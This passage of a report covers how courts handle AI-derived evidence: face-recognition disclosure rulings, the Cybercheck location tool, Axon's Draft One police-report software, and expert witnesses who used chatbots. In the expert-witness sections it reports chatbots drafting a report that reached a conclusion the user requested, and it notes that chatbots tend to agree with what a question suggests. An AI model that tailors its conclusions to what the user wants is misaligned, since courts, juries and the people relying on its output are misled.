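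Arteaga never received the details he had won the right to see. According to New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency to cops’ use* (2024), prosecutors said they could not provide them, largely because the match had been made in another state. By then Arteaga had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so that he could return to his children. Tamar Lerer of the state public defender's office told the Monitor that prosecutors in other cases were also failing to supply the information and telling defense lawyers to subpoena it themselves.

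### *Miles*: what New Jersey requires now

*State v. Tybear Miles* (Fasciale, 2026), a unanimous decision by New Jersey's highest court, reconsidered these rules in a murder case. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in June 2021, police showed video recorded about two blocks away to an informant. The informant had not seen the shooting but recognized a man known as "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram name. An officer ran the man's profile photograph through a face-recognition system and reported a "positive match" for Tybear Miles.

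That description was overstated. The records show two searches, one of which ranked Miles eighth of ten candidates. No witness identified him as the shooter, and a bystander had given police a note with a different surname. Michael King, a biometrics expert who filed a brief, explained that these systems find similarities, not matches, and that police may set a low threshold so the list of candidates is always full.

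The prosecution said it would not use the search at trial and that the informant's tip would have led to Miles anyway. The court thought Miles was entitled to dispute this, and to use information about the search to challenge the investigation and suggest that someone else was responsible. But it rejected the lower courts' assumption that every defendant should automatically receive all 13 items from *Arteaga*. The two rulings compare as follows:

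| Information requested | *Arteaga* (2023) | *Miles* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Software's name, maker, version and year | Ordered | Required |
| Source code | Ordered | Not yet; Miles must show a particular need |
| Facial measurements used and their weights | Ordered | Not specifically addressed; not required yet if proprietary |
| Error rates and how the maker calculated them | Ordered | Key performance measures required, including public documents on error rates |
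| Results in NIST's face-recognition tests | Ordered | Required |
| Original image used for the search | Ordered | Required |
| Edited copies and a list of the edits | Ordered | Required |
| Matching database photograph and its score or rank | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
| Explanation of the scores | Ordered | Required |
| List of candidates | Already supplied | Partly supplied |
| Database's size, sources, upkeep and access rules | Ordered | Information about the database required |
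| Analyst's report and notes | Ordered | Required |
| Analyst's name and qualifications | Ordered | Required |

For the source code, Fasciale followed *Pickett*, the New Jersey TrueAllele case, in requiring the defendant to show a particular need once the prosecution shows good reason to protect a trade secret. Arteaga supported his request with an expert's declaration, but Miles's lawyer admitted at oral argument that he did not know whether the code would be useful.

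The court's priorities seem sensible. A defense lawyer can hardly explain why a program's code matters without knowing which program the police used. For someone ranked eighth out of ten, the original photograph, any edits to it and the names ranked above his are also likely to be more useful than the code.

Even this basic information may be hard to obtain. The New Jersey State Police had no record of a search for Miles, and the public defender's office said it was unclear where the results had come from. The justices let the trial judge choose a remedy if the prosecution fails to comply.

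The privacy group EPIC, which filed a brief in the case, describes the ruling in *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (EPIC, 2026) as requiring the state to disclose any use of the technology. The opinion is more cautious, saying that basic information will be the minimum "in most cases." Arteaga and Miles also already knew that police had searched for their faces, whereas a defendant who is never told about a search is unlikely to ask for its records.

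### Cybercheck: results that nobody could reproduce

Defense lawyers faced a further problem with Cybercheck, the location system from the Akron investigation, because most of the information they wanted did not exist. WIRED's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024) identified 13 cases in which prosecutors had intended to use Cybercheck reports at trial.

Prosecutors charged the Akron suspect, Phillip Mendoza, over a shooting on August 2, 2020, that killed a 20-month-old boy. Search warrants to Sprint and Google produced nothing that placed Mendoza's phone at the scene. Cybercheck then reported that his "cyber profile," a collection of names, email addresses and other identifiers, had contacted two wireless devices near the shooting. It gave this finding an accuracy of 93.13%.

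But a police employee had apparently entered the wrong date, so this first report placed Mendoza there on August 20. The second report, with the correct date, showed him in contact with the same devices at the same time of day for the same length of time. Cybercheck's maker, Global Intelligence, told WIRED that it stood by both reports because people often return to places, but that does not explain why every other detail was the same.

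Mendoza's lawyer, Donald Malarcik, demanded the code. Mosher, the company's founder, had testified that it was a million lines long. According to Malarcik, experts in a separate case saw only a couple of hundred lines, which searched public websites for information about a person. They did not find the part that supposedly turned this information into a location.

The code would not have been enough, because Cybercheck does not keep the data behind its conclusions. Mosher testified that it does not record where it gets its information, how it connects one item to another, or how it calculates a particular accuracy figure. He said there was far too much data to store. An expert could rerun a face-recognition search if the police had kept the image and the database, but nobody could rerun the Cybercheck search in Mendoza's case that way.

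Mosher answered that a skilled investigator could reach the same results from public information. Researchers at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organization where he had taken courses, doubted this. They said that to learn that a device had contacted a wireless network, an investigator would have to intercept the signal or get access to the device or the network's logs, none of which is public.

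The accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. Mosher testified that only one of about 2,900 location searches was wrong. The report on Mendoza listed its accuracy as 93.13%, and one in a Texas murder case listed 97.25%. If these percentages were typical and measured the chance that a location was right, roughly 80 to 200 of the 2,900 searches should have been wrong. Several police agencies told WIRED or each other that they could not confirm some of Cybercheck's findings. In one case, an email provider said that an address Cybercheck had linked to a suspect had never existed.

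Brad Gessner, chief counsel to the prosecutor in Summit County, which includes Akron, defended the reports used at trial on the grounds that they matched what detectives had found independently. That match is weaker support than it sounds, because in Mendoza's case the police had given Cybercheck a name, a place and a date and asked whether it could put him there. A system that tended to return a positive result would match the detectives' findings whether or not they were right.

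Reliability hearings were more effective than requests for data. Prosecutors withdrew the report on Mendoza two days before a *Daubert* hearing, and later withdrew Cybercheck reports in three more murder cases. In the Texas case, prosecutors gave up halfway through the hearing, before the defense had cross-examined Mosher. According to Cybercheck, the suspect's profile had contacted a wireless printer near the crime scene, but nobody could find the printer. Colorado prosecutors dropped charges in another case after defense investigators looked into Mosher's claims about his past testimony.

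Losing the report did not necessarily end a prosecution. Mendoza pleaded guilty in August 2024 and received a sentence of at least 15 years, and the Texas jury convicted the defendant without hearing the Cybercheck evidence. In two Akron murder trials, the defense lawyers did not challenge the reports. Both juries convicted, and an appeals court upheld the verdicts.

Judges in the cases of four other murder defendants in the county refused to admit Cybercheck evidence unless the company gave the defense its source code. Prosecutors appealed several of these rulings. In September 2024, an Ohio appeals court found that the trial court was wrong to exclude the reports, for reasons unrelated to whether the technology worked.

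Police can also rely on a report that a jury may never see. New York State Police cited Cybercheck in a 2023 criminal complaint over a 20-year-old murder. Gomez (2024) reported in *News 12 uncovers ‘questionable’ AI evidence used by state police* that their messages with Mosher showed the police knew local prosecutors had concerns about the evidence. In an Illinois child-abduction case, by contrast, a police sergeant could not use a Cybercheck report to get a search warrant because it contained no evidence for its findings.

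## Police reports drafted by AI: Axon's Draft One

Hundreds of American police departments use Draft One, software from the body-camera maker Axon, to write police reports, according to *AI is writing police reports* (Fradella and White, 2026). These reports may raise a confrontation problem even though the officer who signs each one was at the scene and can testify. An officer who reads the software's account soon after an event may later repeat it in court, believing it to be a memory.

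### What the officer edits and what disappears

Axon announced Draft One in spring 2024. The following year EFF, a digital rights group, used public records and Axon's manuals to work out how police use it:

1. Draft One transcribes the sound from an officer's body camera. It does not process the video.
2. A variant of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative, with bracketed placeholders where the officer should add details such as what a suspect looked like.
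3. The officer fills in or deletes the placeholders and corrects any mistakes.
4. The officer signs an acknowledgement, copies the text into the department's records system and closes the window. The draft then disappears.

Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025) reproduces the default acknowledgement, in which officers confirm that they have reviewed the report in detail, believe it matches their recollection, and are willing to testify to its accuracy. Departments can reword this statement or turn it off.

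Fradella and White report that officers in a pilot in Warren, Michigan, had to write as little as 10% of a narrative themselves. Once the draft is gone, nobody can check how much of a particular report the officer wrote. Axon's log shows who ran Draft One and when, but not which words the software produced. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they could not even list the reports written with it. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office found more than 3,000 from a period of about four months, but only because each contained a disclosure that staff could search for.

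Axon chose not to keep the drafts. One of its product managers told a police audience that this was "by design," because the company did not want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. Another Axon employee said that nobody expects an officer with a word processor to save every version. A company spokesperson made a similar argument in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, adding that a human officer must edit, review and approve every report. The comparison with a word processor is weak because a Draft One report combines an officer's account with text generated by a company's software, while an officer who rewrites his own sentence is the source of both versions.

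Axon offers a setting that inserts obvious errors into each draft and stops the officer from continuing until he corrects them. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, used it during a 90-day trial, then decided that Draft One saved too little time to justify the cost. In nearby Heber City, the police chief did not know the setting existed. The setting is a reasonable check on whether officers read the draft at all, but an officer who deletes an absurd sentence can still miss a false one that sounds plausible.

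### Absurd errors and plausible ones

The best-known mistake by this kind of software comes from Heber City, where Sergeant Rick Keel told a local television station in December 2025 that an AI-written report had described an officer turning into a frog. The body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background. Outlets such as Axios spread the story in January 2026 (*How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog*, 2026).

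The error may have nothing to do with Axon. The department was testing both Draft One and a cheaper rival, Code Four, and the original report, FOX 13's *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer*, does not make clear which program was responsible. The city's police chief had also told a very similar story in late October about a different Utah department and a *Harry Potter* film, so both stories may come from a single anecdote. Either way, the error was easy to catch because no reader could believe it.

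Australia's ABC News reported a more worrying error in October 2026. According to Fradella and White, a Draft One report stated that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but on the body-camera footage the woman said there were "no threats or anything like that." An officer caught the mistake while testing the software on an old case. The false sentence fits the rest of the story, so a tired officer who had handled several similar calls that week could easily miss it, and a prosecutor might bring a more serious charge because of it.

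Draft One uses only audio, so it can also misinterpret an exchange that it has transcribed perfectly. EFF gives the example of a suspect who keeps saying "yeah" to show that he is listening. The software might treat this as agreement with what the officer has just said, or even as a confession.

### Studies of speed and accuracy

Careful review takes time, and Axon sells Draft One mainly as a way to save time. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, tested that claim in a randomized trial of 85 officers and 755 reports, which he describes in RTI International's podcast transcript *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026). Only some of the officers had access to Draft One. Adams's team measured the time between starting a report and filing it, according to Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026), which identifies the department as Manchester, New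 Hampshire. Officers spent nearly an hour on each report. Adams says Axon had advertised time savings of 82%, but the trial found none.

When the researchers later asked the same officers whether Draft One had saved them time, about half said yes. Adams attributes this to wishful thinking, which is probably part of the explanation, but an average saving of zero could also mean that some officers worked faster and others slower. Either way, the result is a reason for caution about testimonials. Keel says AI saves him six to eight hours a week, and another Heber City sergeant reported finishing an hour's work in eight minutes, but neither figure comes from a controlled comparison.

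Other evidence is consistent with the trial's findings. Anchorage's police tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, according to Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025). Adams cites a 2025 study which found that a different AI tool added 18.5 minutes per incident. But the Manchester trial tested an early version of Draft One, and newer language models may do better.

The ACLU, a civil liberties group, describes a more recent study by Adams and colleagues in which 92 officers of the rank of sergeant or above reviewed 80 police reports, 20 of them drafted with Draft One. The officers had an average of 22 years' experience approving reports, but they identified the AI-assisted ones no better than chance. They then rated the reports for clarity, completeness, grammar, accuracy and usefulness. The AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read. Their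 overall quality was not reliably different, but the officers rated them less accurate, by enough to move a typical report from about the 50th percentile to the 36th.

This is weaker evidence of actual errors than it sounds, because the ratings measure how accurate a report seemed to an experienced reader rather than how many mistakes it contained when checked against the footage. The accuracy result also had a p-value of 0.038, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise by chance 3.8% of the time if the two groups were equal. With five ratings, the chance that at least one would fall below the usual 5% threshold by luck would be about 23% if the ratings were independent. A better study would compare drafts and signed reports with the recordings and count how many errors the officers had corrected, but Axon's practice of discarding drafts makes that hard for outsiders.

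Axon says its own studies found no statistically significant racial differences in the completeness, consistency or severity of wording of Draft One's output. In April 2024 it promised a more detailed report on the studies, but more than a year later the Park Record could not find one.

### What the report does before trial

Jurors usually don't read the police report. In criminal cases, the federal hearsay exception for public records does not let prosecutors use a report to prove what an officer observed. A report that an officer wrote to help convict someone is also testimonial, so under *Crawford* the prosecution generally has to call the officer.

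Prosecutors read the report when they decide what to charge, and both sides rely on it in plea negotiations. Fradella and White point out that nearly all convictions come from guilty pleas, so the report is often the main account used to resolve a case. A defendant who pleads guilty gives up the chance to cross-examine the officer. For this reason, in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, the law professor Andrew Ferguson treats the report as a "foundational building block" of criminal justice that generated text might contaminate.

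Judges also use these documents early in a case, when there is no jury and often no witness. On October 29, 2026, an Arizona trooper stopped Anthony Quidera, who according to court records was driving at over 100 miles per hour, and arrested him for drunk driving. Henderson (2026), in *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure*, reports that the trooper's written statement mentioned a smell of alcohol and ended with a notice that another company's product, Truleo, had helped generate the report, though all the facts came "solely" from the officer's account. Daniel Fenzel, a commissioner of the Maricopa County court, wrote that he could not meaningfully weigh the allegations without knowing whether AI had written them. He found no probable cause and released Quidera, who then failed to appear for his trial date.

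The decision looks harsh if the trooper dictated what he saw and smelled, as the notice suggests. A microphone cannot detect alcohol on someone's breath, so that observation would have had to come from him. But Fenzel had to rely on a written statement, and the notice did not explain what "assistance" meant. Asking the trooper a few questions might have cleared this up.

### Whose memory is it?

When a case does go to trial, the officer may testify a year or more after the event and will probably reread the report first. Adams argues that writing a report helps an officer remember an event better than reviewing one does. He suggests asking a police sergeant which report he would remember after a year, one he wrote or one he only read. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief who appeared on the podcast with him, worries that an officer might tell a defense lawyer, "I don't know, the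 AI wrote that, I signed it."

An officer who mistakes details from the AI narrative for memories may be a bigger problem than one who disclaims the report. Later information can change a person's memory of an event, so the ACLU wants officers to record their own recollections before they see an AI narrative. Adams similarly suggests that officers start with their own notes or a spoken account and let the software tidy them up. In Portage, Michigan, officers with Draft One now say their observations aloud at the scene so that the camera records them, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). This seems like an improvement because the recording shows what the officer noticed before any software was involved.

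Draft One can add details that the officer doesn't remember. A sergeant in Oklahoma City and his dog had searched for suspects for nearly an hour. The AI wrote a draft report in eight seconds and included another officer's remark about the color of the suspects' car. According to Fortune (2024), the sergeant did not remember hearing the remark, but he praised the draft as "100% accurate."

Suppose the case goes to trial and the prosecutor asks the sergeant what color the car was, but he cannot remember. Evidence law has long-standing rules for this situation, but they assume that a report reflects what its author knew.

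The prosecutor would probably start by refreshing the sergeant's recollection. The sergeant would read the report silently, put it down and testify from memory. The report does not become evidence, but under Rule 612 of the Federal Rules of Evidence the defense can inspect it and question him about it. This procedure is supposed to revive something the witness once knew, but the sergeant may be learning the color from the page and passing on another officer's claim as if it were his own. That resembles what Longoni did with Rast's notes in *Smith*, except that Longoni knew whose work he was using. The defense would get the signed report, in which the car's color looks like any other detail. The draft would show that the color was there before the sergeant typed anything. Without it, the defense lawyer would have to find the remark in almost an hour of audio.

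If reading the report does not help the sergeant remember, the prosecutor can turn to recorded recollection, a hearsay exception that allows a party to read a record aloud to the jury. The witness must have once known the fact, must have made or adopted the record while the fact was fresh in his memory, and must be able to show that the record accurately reflects what he knew. Draft One's acknowledgement helps the prosecution because signing a report is a way of adopting it, but it does not prove that the sergeant ever knew the color of the car. To decide that, a judge would want to know whether the detail came from him or from the software. If the draft is gone, the judge has to ask the sergeant, who has just said he cannot remember.

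The defense can also use the report to impeach the sergeant with a prior inconsistent statement. If he testifies that the car was blue but his signed report describes it as red, the lawyer can point out the difference and suggest that he is unreliable. The sergeant can answer that the software wrote "red" and he failed to notice. The lawyer can check this if the AI draft is available, but otherwise jurors have no good way to tell an honest explanation from an invented one. EFF warns that an officer who lied in a report could use the same excuse.

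### Cross-examination with and without the draft

The draft can matter when the officer's choice of words is in dispute. In a hypothetical case, an officer questions a man after a fight outside a bar. The officer says, "So you came out and hit him first," and the man says "yeah" while the officer is still talking. The signed report states that the man admitted striking the first blow. At trial, the defense lawyer plays the recording and suggests that the man said "yeah" only to show he was listening. The officer replies that the man nodded as he spoke, just outside the camera's view.

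If the department kept the draft, the lawyer can compare it with the report. If the sentence about the admission is identical in both, she can get the officer to agree that the software wrote it from the audio alone, so it could not have been based on a nod. She can then ask whether he added anything about a nod when he reviewed the draft, and he has to say no. Jurors might reasonably conclude that he accepted the software's interpretation and found a reason for it later.

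The comparison could also help the prosecution. If the draft recorded only that the man answered "yeah," the officer must have changed this to "admitted" himself, soon after the event. That would support his claim that he saw something the microphone missed. The lawyer could still ask why he made the wording stronger without mentioning the nod.

If the draft is gone, the lawyer can play the recording and point out that the report does not mention a nod. But when she asks who chose the word "admitted," the officer can say that he reviewed the report and it matches what he remembers, and she has nothing to contradict him with. Running Draft One on the recording again would not show who chose the word, because the software might produce different wording, and Axon may have updated it since.

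The defense is still much better off with Draft One than in the Cybercheck cases, where the company had not kept the underlying data. A lawyer with the body-camera recording can check most of what a report attributes to a suspect. But the head of Utah's association of criminal defense lawyers told the Park Record that taking an AI-drafted report at face value would be unethical, and that checking the footage in more cases would add to the work of overloaded public defenders.

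### Disclosure laws and prosecutors' refusals

California has gone furthest in requiring police to keep drafts. Its SB 524 became law on October 10, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025). Public.Law's *Penal Code section 13663* requires a police report written even partly with AI to name the program and include the sentence "This report was written either fully or in part using artificial intelligence." The officer must sign to verify that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The department must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the final report. It must also record who used the AI and, according to the California Senate, which video or audio footage the report relied on.

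While the bill was pending, EFF pointed out that Draft One could not comply because it did not save drafts at the time. Axon would have to change the product for California police to use it lawfully.

Under the law, only the signed report counts as an officer's statement, according to the bill summary that CalMatters publishes. This affects impeachment, because it probably means that a lawyer cannot present the draft as something the officer once said. The rule is fair to officers, who should not have to answer for a sentence they deleted because it was wrong. But the lawyer in the bar-fight example would only need the draft to show what the officer changed and what he left alone, and the summary does not mention any ban on such questions.

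The retention rule may also have a gap. The statute defines a first draft as the "initial document or narrative produced solely by artificial intelligence," according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*. An officer can run Draft One more than once on the same recording. If he discards the first version and edits the second, the department could apparently comply by keeping a draft he never used.

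Utah's disclosure law is narrower. EFF described the bill as requiring police to disclose when AI has generated a report. A defense lawyer would then know to ask about the software, but would have to rely on the officer's memory to learn which parts it wrote.

Some prosecutors have acted without waiting for legislation. In 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, told police that it would not accept any narrative produced with AI assistance. It left open reconsidering as the technology improves. Rude Vulture's *Police increasingly using Generative AI to Write Police Reports Despite Great Dangers* quotes the office's concern that officers would sign, under penalty of perjury, reports containing errors "so small that they will be missed in review." In 2026, Kym Worthy, the prosecutor in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit, warned police chiefs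 by letter that AI errors could jeopardize cases. She is working on a policy for the county's departments.

Maricopa County's prosecutors have concentrated on the wording of disclosures. In November 2026 they emailed police agencies about this, as Grigg (2026) reported in *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*. The office proposed standard language after a commissioner found too little information about AI's role in two cases, Quidera's and a domestic violence arrest in the town of Gilbert, according to The Phoenix Focal's *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). A notice identifying the parts the software wrote would have answered much of Fenzel's question, but a defense lawyer who doubted the notice would still need the original draft to check it.

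## Expert witnesses who rely on chatbots

Services such as ChatGPT keep a history of each user's conversations, so experts who use them to write reports can often show a court what the chatbot wrote, whereas officers who use Draft One usually cannot. A lawyer may therefore be able to question the expert and check the answers against the chat history.

The best-documented cases are civil, so the Confrontation Clause does not apply to them. Each side can still question the other's experts at trial, and usually also before trial in a deposition, where the expert answers under oath. Criminal defendants seldom get to depose an expert, so a cross-examiner in a civil case has a better chance of finding out what a chatbot contributed.

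### A forgotten prompt

*Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), decided by a New York court that handles wills and trusts, concerned a family trust that owned a vacation property on Cat Island in the Bahamas. The beneficiary, Owen Weber, argued that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold it many years earlier. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the delay had cost.

Ranson imagined a sale in 2004 that raised $250,000, and used the performance of a Vanguard index fund to estimate what the money would have earned. He cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft's chatbot, Copilot. When he testified, he could not recall what he had typed, say which sources Copilot had used, or explain how it arrived at an answer.

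The judge, Jonathan Schopf, asked Copilot on a court computer what $250,000 invested in the fund from December 31, 2004 through January 31, 2021 would be worth. It returned $949,070.97, which differed from Ranson's figure. The same question on two more court computers produced $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Schopf acknowledged that the differences were small but thought any variation called Copilot's reliability into question.

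Chatbots normally choose at random among likely next words, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The three figures were within about 0.3% of each other, but they could all have been wrong by much more. The first figure implies growth of about 8.6% a year, which anyone could have compared with the fund's published returns. Schopf could not repeat Ranson's query, because nobody knew what his prompt was. Their figures may have differed because Ranson asked a different question, because Microsoft had updated Copilot, or by chance.

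Schopf then asked Copilot if it was reliable, and it replied "You bet." But when he asked about using its calculations in court, it recommended that experts verify them first. He took the replies as a sign that Copilot's developers knew it needed supervision. They probably did, but a chatbot's description of itself is weak evidence of its accuracy.

Ordinary questions damaged Ranson's opinion more than questions about Copilot did. Schopf had already rejected the opinion on other grounds. Ranson had started his calculation more than three years before the trust owned the property, and his damages report left out the $485,000 from its 2022 sale. He had also skipped the analysis he called the industry standard because it cost too much. Ranson had made these choices himself, so a lawyer could make him explain them. His only defense of Copilot was that his field generally accepted such tools,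 and he could not name a publication that supported this.

Schopf contrasted this with *Wakefield*, in which experts had explained TrueAllele's mathematics at a full *Frye* hearing. He ruled that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before they introduce it, and that it should go through a *Frye* hearing. The ruling may not cover what Ranson did. Schopf defined AI-assisted material separately from AI-generated material, and he mentioned only the second kind when he stated the disclosure duty. A lawyer could argue that an expert who only checks his own arithmetic with a chatbot has nothing to disclose.

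### 350 pages of ChatGPT logs

In a 2026 Texas trial, the lawyers had the prompts that an expert witness had given a chatbot. The case arose from a 2020 explosion at Watson Grinding, a Houston manufacturing plant, where gas leaking from a faulty hose exploded, killing three people and destroying roughly 200 homes. Koebler (2026) reports in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault* that homeowners sued 3M, alleging among other things that it had not properly serviced the plant's gas detection system. 3M hired Josh Autenrieth, a mechanical engineer, to assess its work. He received $90,000 for a 30-page report, according to Plagiarism Today's *Expert Witness Caught Using AI to Write Report* (2026).

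A plaintiffs' lawyer noticed that a five-page document called a "citation overlay" looked as if a chatbot had written it. Autenrieth's deposition stopped for three hours while he collected his 350 pages of ChatGPT logs.

Swift (2026), in *AI prompts in discovery*, reconstructs the main exchange from the logs. On June 10, Autenrieth asked ChatGPT to "create an exceptional expert witness report" defending 3M and to "show how 3M is 0% at fault." Seventeen minutes later he had a draft. It began with a neutral sentence about evaluating 3M's work and described legal fault as a matter for the court, but it concluded that 3M bore "0% technical causative responsibility." Plagiarism Today adds that Autenrieth uploaded pictures of gas detection equipment and asked ChatGPT what he was looking at.

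The plaintiffs claimed that ChatGPT had created more than 80% of the report, according to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*. Irish Legal News' *Expert witness’ exposed ChatGPT prompts highlight risk of AI use* puts the share at 85% to 90%. These percentages are hard to interpret because a chatbot can write most of the words in a report whose findings came from the expert. The plaintiffs' lawyer called Autenrieth to the stand, where he admitted that ChatGPT had produced most of the report but defended his expert credentials.

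The jury found 3M 30% at fault. Irish Legal News puts the plaintiffs' total award at $61 million, while Swift writes that the jury ordered 3M itself to pay $61.5 million. 3M is appealing. It is unclear how much the prompts influenced the jurors, who also had to consider what 3M's technician had done.

Autenrieth might have already investigated properly, decided that 3M was blameless, and wanted help only with the writing. A lawyer can test that explanation by asking for notes and calculations from before June 10. The question about the pictures counts against that explanation because it suggests he was relying on ChatGPT to identify equipment he was supposed to understand.

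A lawyer who has the exact prompt can also change it to ask ChatGPT to show that 3M was 100% at fault. If ChatGPT produces an equally confident report, jurors can see that the conclusion came from the instruction rather than from facts about the gas detectors. But this would not prove that 3M was at fault, because a report written to reach a requested conclusion can still be correct. The plaintiffs therefore needed their own evidence about the detectors.

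Swift, a computer scientist, expects experts to become more careful now that they know opponents may read their prompts. Instead of asking for "0%," an expert could ask for five versions of a report and pick the most helpful, leaving no record of what he wanted. But a complete log would still contain the four other versions, and a lawyer could ask why he rejected them.

### Citations to articles that do not exist

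A lawyer can sometimes catch a chatbot's mistake without seeing any logs. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, the plaintiffs challenged a Minnesota law against using deepfakes to influence elections. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, defended the law with a written declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on AI and misinformation. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The plaintiffs' lawyers discovered the fabrication before Hancock disclosed that he had used AI.

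Hancock said he had pasted his own bullet points into OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to draft short paragraphs. Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes his attempt to reconstruct one prompt, which ended with the placeholder "[cite]." He meant this as a reminder to himself, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert admits to ChatGPT ‘hallucinations’ in court statement*, but GPT-4o apparently replaced it with an invented source.

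This is plausible, but Hancock admitted that he could not remember exactly what he had typed. In Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs’ Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison’s Motion* (2024), the plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that ChatGPT's logs would contain his prompts, and that comparing the logs with the declaration would show whether he had edited the draft "extensively," as he claimed. They asked Ellison's office to have him preserve the logs, but the case was at an early stage and the judge ruled before they could obtain them.

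Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota accepted in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude* (2025) that the mistake was innocent, and she did not fault Hancock for using AI in his research. But he had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and he had not run the citations through the reference software he normally uses for academic articles. She wrote that the fake sources had shattered his credibility, and she refused to consider his testimony. She also suggested that lawyers may now have to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they checked its output.

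Hancock stood by his claims and offered real sources to replace the false ones. For his claim that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text, he now cited an editorial he had co-written. But the plaintiffs' lawyers quoted a passage from it reporting that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. They argued in their brief that the editorial only speculates that deepfakes could be more deceptive.

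If they read it correctly, the false citations hid a weak claim. Hancock said the claim was in his bullet points before GPT-4o drafted anything, so a lawyer could have asked him what research he had in mind when he wrote it. The answer would not have been in any chat log, because the question concerns his own reasoning.

### Which records to ask for

A lawyer who wants to question an expert about a chatbot should ask for several kinds of record:

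| Record | What the lawyer can do with it |
|---|---|
| Prompts | See whether the expert asked an open question or requested a conclusion |
| Uploaded files | Find relevant evidence that the chatbot never received |
| Full outputs, including rejected ones | Find answers that the expert left out |
| Edits | Compare the chatbot's draft with the signed report |
| Model version and settings | Run the prompts again under the same conditions |

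Ranson could not supply any of the details about his prompt. Autenrieth's logs contained his prompts and ChatGPT's drafts, which were enough to show where much of his report came from. The model version and settings matter most when someone reruns a prompt. One common setting, temperature, controls how much randomness goes into each answer. A company may also change or withdraw a model before trial, and a new run may then reveal little about the original.

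Courts are starting to order parties to disclose the prompts their experts give chatbots. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut. The group's expert, the Harvard historian Naomi Oreskes, used GPT-4o to pick out relevant documents. In May 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the group to disclose any prompts that Oreskes "or her team" had used for her report. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal decision to treat an expert's prompts as part of a method that the other side may examine.

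Judge Vernon Oliver upheld the order in November and added a second reason, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). The federal civil rules require an expert's report to include the basis for each opinion. Oliver held that prompts are part of that basis if they determine which documents the expert reads. The federal criminal rules require prosecutors to disclose the "bases and reasons" for an expert's opinions, so a defendant could try the same argument.

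The foundation has until December 18, 2026 to comply, but it may have little to hand over. E&E News' *Climate lawsuit hints at how courts may treat AI* reports that the foundation told Shell in 2025 it had not stored experimental prompts, and later objected that the order covered material that does not exist. Shell faces the same difficulty as the defendants in the Cybercheck cases, who could not obtain data that Cybercheck's maker had never kept.

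Whether the other side can see a prompt may also depend on who typed it. Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026) describes a ruling that shielded a plaintiff's own ChatGPT conversations as work product, which is material that one side prepares for a lawsuit and can usually keep from the other. The plaintiff had to reveal only which discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT. A client might therefore be tempted to question the chatbot privately and give the expert the most useful answer. The expert might then have to disclose the answer while the prompt stayed secret.

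### Using a tool or passing on its conclusion

Experts have always used tools they cannot fully explain, and few judges would object to a spell-checker. Provinzino objected to experts who give up their own judgment in favor of ready-made answers. One way to tell whether an expert has done this is to ask what would be left of the opinion without the chatbot.

Winston & Strawn's *EDNY Allows Experts Use of ChatGPT to Confirm Alternative Design* describes a product liability case in which an expert finished his report before asking ChatGPT about the alternative design he proposed. The judge let him testify. He had reached his opinion by other means, so a lawyer would have a good deal to question him about even without the chatbot. ChatGPT's confirmation may be weak evidence, because chatbots often agree with whatever a question suggests. The opposing lawyer would still want to see how he had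 worded his question.

Autenrieth is closer to the other extreme. If ChatGPT supplied the reasoning as well as the words, he was in a similar position to Longoni, the substitute analyst in *Smith* who relied on Rast's notes. But Rast could have come to court to explain her notes, while nobody at OpenAI could have explained why ChatGPT gave a particular reason for clearing 3M. A lawyer can expose that reliance by asking Autenrieth to explain each step of the analysis without the report in front of him.

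Oreskes does not clearly belong to either group. She described her method as using "AI as a sieve," and she could presumably defend her reading of the documents GPT-4o selected. But without it, she might have read different documents and formed a different opinion. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, ran the review, so he could probably answer some questions about it that she could not. Neither could say with confidence why GPT-4o had filtered out a particular document.

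If Shell's lawyers had the exact prompts, their own expert could rerun the search on the same documents and read the ones GPT-4o left out. If any of those contradicted Oreskes, a lawyer could show them to her at trial and ask whether they changed her mind.

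## Computer evidence outside the United States: the Post Office and ByLock cases

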